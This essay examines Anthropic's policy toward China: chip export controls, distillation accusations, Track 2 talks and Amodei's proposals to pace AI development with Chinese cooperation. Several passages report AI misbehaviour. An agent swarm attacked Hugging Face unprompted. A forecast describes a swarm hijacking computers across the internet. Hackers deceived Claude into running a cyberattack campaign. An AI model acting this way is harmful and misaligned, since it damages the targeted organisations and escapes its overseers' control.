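# Anthropic's stance on competition with China and its support for international AI safety cooperation

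## What is the apparent conflict in Anthropic's position on China?

Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude AI models, asks the United States government to keep China behind in AI, chiefly by denying it advanced chips. It also says that the gravest risks of AI call for coordination with China. These positions appear to conflict because Anthropic wants help from the same government it wants to hold back.

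Both requests go back to a dilemma Anthropic has faced since its founding. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a company that declines to build AI may simply leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while a company that builds it too fast is reckless. Anthropic chose to build powerful models and try to make companies compete on safety. It has also done well commercially. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is currently beating OpenAI. Restrictions on Chinese rivals would therefore suit its business, which is a reason to check its argument about China closely, but not to reject it.

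### Two countries and a few terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs chasing the frontier. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make frontier or near-frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover nearly every developer that matters, and one that left out either country would miss a large part of the problem.

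The best American AI models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the lead is about seven months on average. The true lead may be somewhat larger, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

Much of that lead comes from compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. More compute allows a company to train larger models, serve more customers and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a White House figure that puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. Because American companies develop the most capable chips, the US government can use export controls to limit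 sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to those chips and tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

A lab that is short of chips can make up some of the difference through distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without its owner's permission. The lab sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar responses. This gives it some of the stronger model's ability without paying the full cost of developing it. How much this helps is hard to measure. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation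 eliminates about half of it, but there is little evidence behind that estimate.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks current models are worth studying closely and that developers need time to do it.

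Any agreement to slow down needs verification, so that each party can check that the other is keeping it. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access, to verify safety practices inside a company. Verification is harder between rival states. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

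The last term comes from international relations. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. If American officials restrict chips because they fear Chinese military AI, Chinese officials cannot be sure whether the United States wants its growing lead for protection or for coercion. They prepare for coercion, and their preparations confirm the American fear, even if neither government wants a conflict. Bauschard (2026) applies the idea to AI in *The Race to What?*, warning that a lead Americans regard as a cushion could look to Beijing like "a closing window", and that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort while they still could. He presents this as a danger to take seriously but does not show that Beijing thinks this way.

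### The four claims

Anthropic's position comes down to four claims:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous.
2. The United States should therefore deny China advanced chips and keep ahead.
3. Uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, whoever builds it.
4. Pacing AI across the world needs China's cooperation.

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might lose control of their systems, and if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's May paper also warns of repression, because authoritarian governments have so far depended on human enforcers and powerful AI could remove that limit. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A drone fleet requires minerals, factories and trained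 units, which a better model does not provide by itself, and a country can lead in benchmarks while it trails in robotics or manufacturing. The danger could still be serious, but his objection is relevant to how much the United States should give up to avoid it.

Anthropic calls for tighter export controls and action against distillation because of this danger. The May paper discusses locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In September Amodei went further and wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

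The claim about uncontrolled AI rests on recent events as well as theory. Amodei points to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and to an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, but if he is right, the damage would spread beyond the country whose company made the mistake.

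Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. He also says that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Because the lead is only about seven months, gaining that much time requires either a longer lead, which is the purpose of the chip restrictions, or a slowdown in China too, which is why the last stage of Amodei's three-step plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. Both halves of the China policy can therefore be seen as ways to gain time for safety work. Amodei is open about holding both positions. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports a CBS News interview in which he described his view as "a hawkish position on China" and also acknowledged that the two countries could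 probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

### Why the claims are consistent

No two of the four claims contradict each other, because all four could be true at once. This would be the case if a Chinese lead would be disastrous, the United States is right to keep tight limits on chips, a runaway AI system would harm China as badly as the United States, and China, behind in the race and alarmed by failures in its own models, agrees to a verified limit on the pace of development. Such an agreement is plausible, since Singer expects that China's position may well change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own systems.

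Bauschard nonetheless finds a "deeper contradiction". Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when he turns to China he seems to assume that the same systems will remain obedient tools of the state. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that either Chinese developers lose control of their AI, which is bad for everyone, or they keep control of it, which is bad for democracies. His argument requires only one of these outcomes, so fearing both is not contradictory, though one can doubt how likely each is.

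The four claims conflict only if one also assumes that China will refuse to agree on pacing if it is denied chips. On that assumption, US chip restrictions defeat global pacing. Anthropic believes something close to the opposite. Its May paper states that prospects for productive engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." Both the assumption and Anthropic's view are predictions about how the Chinese government would behave, and logic cannot settle them.

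The added premise may also be partly true. Chip restrictions could make an agreement less likely without ruling it out, in which case it matters how much each extra month of US lead reduces the chance of an agreement. The effect may also depend on the kind of cooperation. Anthropic's May paper was mainly about safety dialogue with Chinese experts, which requires China to give up little. China would give up far more by limiting the pace of development, so evidence that a lead helps with dialogue would not show that it helps secure such a limit.

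### Words, policies and speed

The practical conflict could arise in three different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The conflict could come from the words Anthropic uses. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci grants that the case for export controls may be sound but thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) similarly observe in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that when someone presents a technology proposal together with an attack on the CCP, the party will respond to the attack rather than the proposal. Anthropic could soften its language and keep every restriction it asks for, but only to a limited extent, because it has to persuade American officials that a Chinese lead is dangerous,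 and Beijing can read whatever it tells them.

The policies could do the damage even if the language were faultless, because Chinese labs would still be denied chips. Sheehan and Zhuang recount that Chinese state media saw Amodei's plan as a thinly veiled attempt to shut China out of international AI governance by holding its companies back and then using the resulting lead to build a global safety regime. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have reason to spend on their own chips and to distrust any proposal for restraint from the United States. But the restrictions also give the United States something to trade, and a country that expects to stay behind may prefer limiting the race to losing it. The disagreement is over which effect is stronger.

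Speed is a separate source of conflict, because a country that wants to stay ahead has to keep developing, and its rival has to follow. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises an earlier essay by Amodei as advice that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Taking more care uses time that a country could spend staying ahead. People in China feel the pressure too. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post is translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still advance, so he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the slowdown that the lead was meant to allow will never begin.

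ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown, however, argues that the United States could slow down and lose less of its lead than many people think, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. If that is right, slowing down while staying ahead would be easier than Qian's interviews suggest.

The main positions differ over how serious these conflicts are. Anthropic holds that the United States can compete and cooperate at the same time, by restricting China's access to chips while seeking agreements on dangers that both countries face. Others, including Shultz, would put cooperation first. Shultz argues that Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country that the United States most needs to work with on AI safety. A third camp, which includes President Trump, wants to compete without slowing down. Trump says that "whoever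 wins AI wins," and *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with him.

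## What has Anthropic said and done to keep China behind in AI?

Anthropic was already asking for tighter limits on chips for China by the start of 2025, more than a year before Amodei called for a slowdown. That January, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first administration, published an article supporting stronger export controls. A few weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less. Shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell by about 17 per cent. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important, even though R1's performance at such a low apparent cost had made them look pointless.

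### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

Amodei observes that, other things being equal, companies that spend more on training get better models. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same result for less, and he guessed that these improvements cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's low costs roughly fit that trend, because its V3 model, on which R1 was built, only came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. When training methods get cheaper, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model, so they have no reason to want fewer chips.

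He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. He thought China might then pull ahead overall, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one.

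He did not think smuggling was a fatal weakness in the export controls. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion, but smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $10 billion. He did, however, want the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules still allowed.

Amodei's stated reason was to prevent China from gaining military dominance. He wrote in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He called DeepSeek's staff smart, curious researchers but said they were beholden to an authoritarian government. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described his message more harshly, as a choice between living under all-powerful American-owned AI and living under all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. That criticism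 of the essay is fair, because Amodei says little in it about what would restrain the United States if it alone had such systems.

His forecast has held up only in part. He expected the number of companies able to make strong reasoning models to shrink quickly as training became more expensive. But Epoch now estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind, which is at the low end of the gap he estimated for DeepSeek in January 2025. The two estimates were made using different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the lead does not appear to have grown. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around the limits, and much of what it has said since then is about how they did it.

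Amodei raised a different worry in his interview with ChinaTalk soon after the essay. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests at withholding information useful for making biological weapons. He did not think the model was dangerous yet, but he urged DeepSeek's engineers to take the problem seriously.

### Cutting off Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries until Anthropic banned this in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations from using Claude, wherever they operate, if companies based in countries that Anthropic does not serve own more than 50 per cent of them, directly or indirectly. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security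 concerns* (2025) described this as the first time a major American AI company had publicly blocked customers because of who owned them.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It feared that such customers would build applications for the Chinese military, and that they would use Claude to improve their own AI, through distillation and other techniques, and to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. The worry about competition is at least partly commercial.

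Two months later Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was working for the Chinese state. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security tests, and Claude then carried out most of the work with little human direction. They broke into a few of their targets. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check its account.

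If Anthropic's account is correct, the campaign supports its fear that the Chinese state will use powerful AI aggressively. It gives less support to chip controls, since the hackers used an American model running on American computers. Stopping them required detecting and closing their accounts.

In December 2025, Chhabra made the case to the Senate for concentrating on chips. He said that leadership in AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China is investing heavily in all three but "meaningfully lags only on compute".

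### The comparison with North Korea

In January 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering letting China buy chips one generation behind the best. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei told an audience at Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders, that exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China would be like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also said the US led by "many years". That can only be true of chipmaking, because Anthropic put the US lead in models at several months in May 2026.

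He repeated the comparison that month in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He opposed selling the CCP chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He argued that China is several years away from making enough good chips of its own, and that someone will probably build extremely powerful AI in those years. He dismissed the argument that America wins if the whole world, China included, runs on American technology.

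Chinese companies would use most imported chips for ordinary business, whereas a nuclear weapon has no civilian use. The comparison therefore depends on the claim that powerful AI would give its owner something like the military power of a nuclear arsenal, which Bauschard finds asserted rather than demonstrated. Amodei's best answer is probably the speed of AI progress, since a small lead could matter a great deal if AI is improving itself.

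### The distillation accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending* reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its May paper, Anthropic called the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and described it as one of two ways Chinese labs make up for a shortage of chips.

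The other is getting American chips despite the controls. The May paper cites the case of a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others, who are federally charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

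In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, then alleged that Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models. He said Moonshot had developed an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* reports both this allegation and a post that Amodei published the following week. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models "within a few months" of the best American ones, but does not allow China to equal or overtake the United States.

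In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the answers as its own, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Giving customers Claude's answers under another name is not strictly distillation, though Moonshot could also have used those answers for training. The US government stepped up its own accusations the same month, including in an advisory from its security agencies, alleging "industrial-scale" theft of intellectual property by Chinese companies. Beijing called the claims groundless.

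Outsiders have little evidence by which to judge a particular accusation, because the accounts and exchanges are in Anthropic's own records and Kratsios wrote only that the government had "information". The general claim that Chinese labs rely on distillation has better support. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut.

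The word "theft" is more doubtful. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the objection is to distilling somebody else's model without permission. Anthropic supports a "legislative clarification" that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is unclear.

A successful crackdown on distillation would also recover only some of the lead, because it would leave most of the Chinese labs' other methods untouched. In its article on a slowdown, ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese labs copy methods that American companies have already proved, train on the same specialised data at lower cost and read what American researchers publish.

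### What Amodei asks the government to do

The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains a proposal for slowing AI down and a set of demands for holding China back. NDTV and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* between them report five restrictions:

- no sales of advanced AI chips to China
- no sales of chipmaking equipment
- a crackdown on chip smuggling
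- measures to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries
- stronger protection against the theft of models

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its owner, whereas a lab that distils a model has only its answers and must still train an imitation.

Amodei added to the list in a second essay in November 2026. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as calling for "blocks on remote access to data centres by China" and for security that also protects algorithmic secrets, which are a company's private training methods. He asked Congress to strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

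These demands go further than the Trump administration's policies. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV reports that he has been open to selling China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, and that his administration has held back from sanctioning companies it accuses of distillation. One reason is that China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Blocking remote access would be difficult even if the administration supported it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, said that it would require some monitoring of data centres in several countries, including Japan, and that success would be a matter of degree.

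### Autocracy and carelessness

Anthropic has two reasons for wanting China behind in AI, and people often conflate them. It fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that works as intended. It also fears that Chinese developers will be less careful, so their models will cause accidents or help criminals and terrorists.

On autocracy, Anthropic's May paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have used facial recognition and biometric data to monitor ethnic minorities, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. In that case, Anthropic says, the CCP would have had the first chance to use such a model against American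 infrastructure.

Other evidence concerns whether Chinese labs are careless about safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Labs may, however, run tests that they do not publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model and American models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8 per cent. This large difference concerns misuse, and is weak evidence about whether a Chinese lab is more likely to lose control of its AI.

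The two fears call for different remedies. If every Chinese lab adopted the best American safety practices, the fear of carelessness would fade, but the fear of autocracy would remain and might grow, because a reliable model is more useful to a secret police force. Chip limits suit the fear of autocracy, since they restrict how much AI power the Chinese state can have. They are a clumsy remedy for carelessness because, although they may delay a careless lab from building something dangerous, they also leave it fewer chips for safety tests.

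Anthropic also argues that when two countries are nearly level in AI, companies in both feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. By this argument, a large lead would relieve that pressure on American companies even if Chinese labs were just as careful.

Amodei wrote in the July post that his "primary concern" is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian report on the post, describes the misuse of models for cyber or biological attacks as a secondary concern for Amodei, who applied it to open-weight models from any country. Even successful safety cooperation with China would therefore leave Anthropic's main reason for the chip limits in place. Only a change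 in how the Chinese government might use AI, or firm limits on that use, would remove that reason.

### Does the policy protect Anthropic's business?

Critics suspect a simpler reason: Anthropic wants to protect its business. Chinese companies offer models that are nearly as good as Claude, often at a fraction of the cost, and NDTV describes them as a threat to the market share of Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip controls make it harder for the Chinese companies to train models and serve customers, and rules against distillation protect Anthropic's product more directly. In its May paper, Anthropic also asked the government to promote exports of American AI so that Chinese companies could not win foreign markets on price.

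The share sale added to the suspicion. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to an unresolved commercial tension in the timing of the September essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people were reading that essay, though he took Amodei at his word. Amodei's November essay, with its longer list of restrictions, appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

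The share sale cannot explain where the policy came from, however, because Amodei was arguing for chip controls in January 2025, almost two years before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive then, since DeepSeek was already a lower-priced competitor.

Anthropic's best reply is that its China policy has cost it money. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times when the company cut off Chinese-controlled customers. TRT World put the effect "in the hundreds of millions" of dollars. Anthropic had said that week that its annualised revenue was above $5 billion, so a loss of, say, $250 million a year would have been at most 5 per cent of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that the company has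 "given up revenue" at many points for the sake of its mission.

A sacrifice of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic takes a hard line on China only when it profits from doing so. But the figure is the company's own forecast, with no published breakdown. Anthropic also says some of the customers it cut off might have used Claude to build competing models, so giving up their revenue may have partly protected later sales. The sacrifice also has little bearing on the chip controls, which didn't lose Anthropic any customers. More broadly, Zvi, a close and often critical follower of the company, finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

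In July about 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, which feared that the government would cut off Chinese open-weight models, urged it not to. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market, and Amodei could have supported one because he believes that open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones. Instead, he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. A company interested only in protecting its sales would probably have supported a ban, although doing so would also have angered many start-ups that might buy from it.

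Amodei has also said that Anthropic has "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If that was true in January 2026, cheap Chinese models were not yet hurting Anthropic much, which weakens the commercial explanation. But he said it before Kimi K3 appeared, and a chief executive whose company may soon sell shares has a strong incentive to say it.

None of this shows how much commercial interest influenced Anthropic, and a company can sincerely hold a belief that is also profitable. But the case for chip controls does not depend on Anthropic's motives, because people with very different interests have described the controls' effect. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of the main constraints on their progress and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted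 American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic picked these quotations, and companies that want to buy chips may exaggerate how badly they need them. Even so, the executives' statements are better evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI than anything Anthropic could say itself.

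## What has Anthropic said and done in favour of cooperation with China?

In July 2023, a year and a half before Amodei and Pottinger called for stronger export controls, Anthropic staff met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. Anthropic's ideas about cooperation have since become more ambitious, and by September 2026 Amodei was proposing that the American and Chinese governments work together to try to slow AI progress. But he has been much less specific about how to reach such an agreement than about how to keep chips out of China.

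### The Geneva talks

The Financial Times revealed in 2024 that scientists and policy experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, another AI developer, had met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates in conflicts, mainly in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The White House and British and Chinese officials knew about them. The talks were unofficial, a type of diplomacy known as Track 2, in which experts or former officials of rival countries meet without authority to bind their governments.

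Participants said they discussed the risks of AI, looked for areas of technical cooperation and encouraged investment in safety research. They also debated policy proposals that informed discussions around a UN Security Council meeting on AI that July and Britain's AI summit in November. They planned further talks on how to align AI systems with each society's laws and values. One participant told the newspaper there was no way to set international standards for AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors".

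ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Chinese participants could advise their government but could not promise that any Chinese company would change how it built AI. The account comes from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment on its participation.

The talks show that chip controls don't have to prevent contact between experts. The United States was already blocking exports of high-performance chips to China. Chinese state-backed institutions still took part with their government's knowledge, although discussing risks committed the institutions to very little.

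### Amodei's change of mind about slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the basic recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody will follow it, and that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could meaningfully enforce a promise to stop. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to impose any restraint on it.

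In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi read this as a commitment to keep racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. He agreed with Amodei about export controls but doubted that describing the situation in such adversarial terms would lead to good outcomes.

Amodei was also less cautious in his reasoning about China than about AI itself. In the same essay, he argued that people who are certain AI will destroy humanity had mistaken a theoretical argument about incentives for proof. But his own certainty that authoritarian governments would never slow down also came from an argument about incentives. He may have been right, but such an argument cannot show how the Chinese government would respond to a serious offer.

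Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer, some of it from inside the industry. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the report as more important than the company's disputes with the US government that month. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, through international coordination. They were asking the government to make a slowdown possible, not to begin one.

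Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had been convinced by recursive self-improvement, which he thought had sped AI up drastically since roughly the summer, and by the attack on Hugging Face. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own failure.

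Neither development made China more likely to slow down, so his main objection from January still applied. To avoid this objection, he proposed that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. He had partly expressed this idea in January, when he said that restricting chip sales to China would give democratic countries a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes the September essay as a reversal. This is accurate for American companies, since Amodei had previously thought it futile for them to slow down and now wanted them to do so. His view of China changed less. He still thought a broad agreement would be very hard to get, but he had become more worried about what would happen without one. A negotiation with a small chance of success is more worth attempting when the consequences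 of having no agreement are worse.

### The three-step plan

The first step in Amodei's plan is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators from independent non-profit organisations or perhaps, one day, from government. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. 龙玥's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese financial news report, describes a CBS interview in which Amodei suggested that evaluators could also tell companies what pace of development evaluators can keep up with, which might help set a speed limit.

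In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that this includes an exemption from antitrust law.

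The third step is global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while acknowledging how hard it is to check compliance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", which he called by far the most advanced autocracy in AI. He does not insist that the steps happen in order, so governments could begin talking to China before American companies had settled their own rules.

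Amodei divided possible agreements with China into four levels of increasing ambition. The Indian Express and The New Indian Express between them describe the levels:

1. a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons
2. tests of powerful models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend
3. a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
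4. a full pause

Amodei is most hopeful about a biological weapons ban. In remarks that appear in *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to him, he said he hoped Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping could agree on one when they met in September. He described a speed limit as a longer-term aim and said, "I think that's going to be very difficult," because countries have military reasons to keep advancing. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

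### What the four levels would ask of China

A ban on AI help with biological weapons looks easy because an engineered disease could spread to any country, including the one that released it. Amodei told CBS, speaking about bioterrorism, that "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz objected to the word "even". The blog post *Silly* makes the more substantial objection that the United States could not detect a secret, AI-assisted Chinese weapons programme until it was too late.

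These comments concern two different promises. The first is that each government would prevent terrorists from getting help from AI, which China has strong reasons of its own to do even if nobody is checking. The second is that neither government would use AI in its own weapons laboratories. A government that wanted such weapons could fear terrorists and still have a reason to cheat, so Amodei's argument that China does not want bioterrorism supports the first promise much better than the second.

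Even the first promise could require real changes in China. Some leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, and people who download one can try to remove its safeguards. To keep these models from giving terrorists dangerous help, the Chinese government might have to make companies remove some biological knowledge from them or stop releasing the strongest ones openly. The United States would have to do the same with American open-weight models.

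Tests before release would help prevent misuse, since outsiders mostly get access to a model when a company releases it. They would do less about the dangers that changed Amodei's mind, because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it, and agents can escape control during training or testing. Amodei recognises this in his proposals for American law, which would require risk assessments of models that companies train and use internally. An agreement with China would also need to cover these models to reduce the risk of losing control.

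The speed limit would address recursive self-improvement directly, but it is the least developed part of Amodei's proposal. He models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nothing can yet measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Amodei concedes that limits on the inputs to AI development, rather than its outputs, may be "gameable".

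Timing is another problem. Amodei argued that the United States could widen its lead over the next three to five years, giving both countries more room to negotiate limits later. But he also fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, the more ambitious agreements might come years after the danger. American companies could slow down in the meantime, and the first two levels could come sooner, but a careless Chinese company could keep building more powerful agents.

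### What Amodei added in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei restated the third step, that the United States should seek China's cooperation on safety while still "holding the line on export controls". He named China, whereas his September outline had referred to authoritarian governments. In a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation.

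He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In January he had also ruled out a substantial slowdown, but by November he was proposing laws to bring one about, at least in the United States.

Those laws would follow five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The rules could also block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security.

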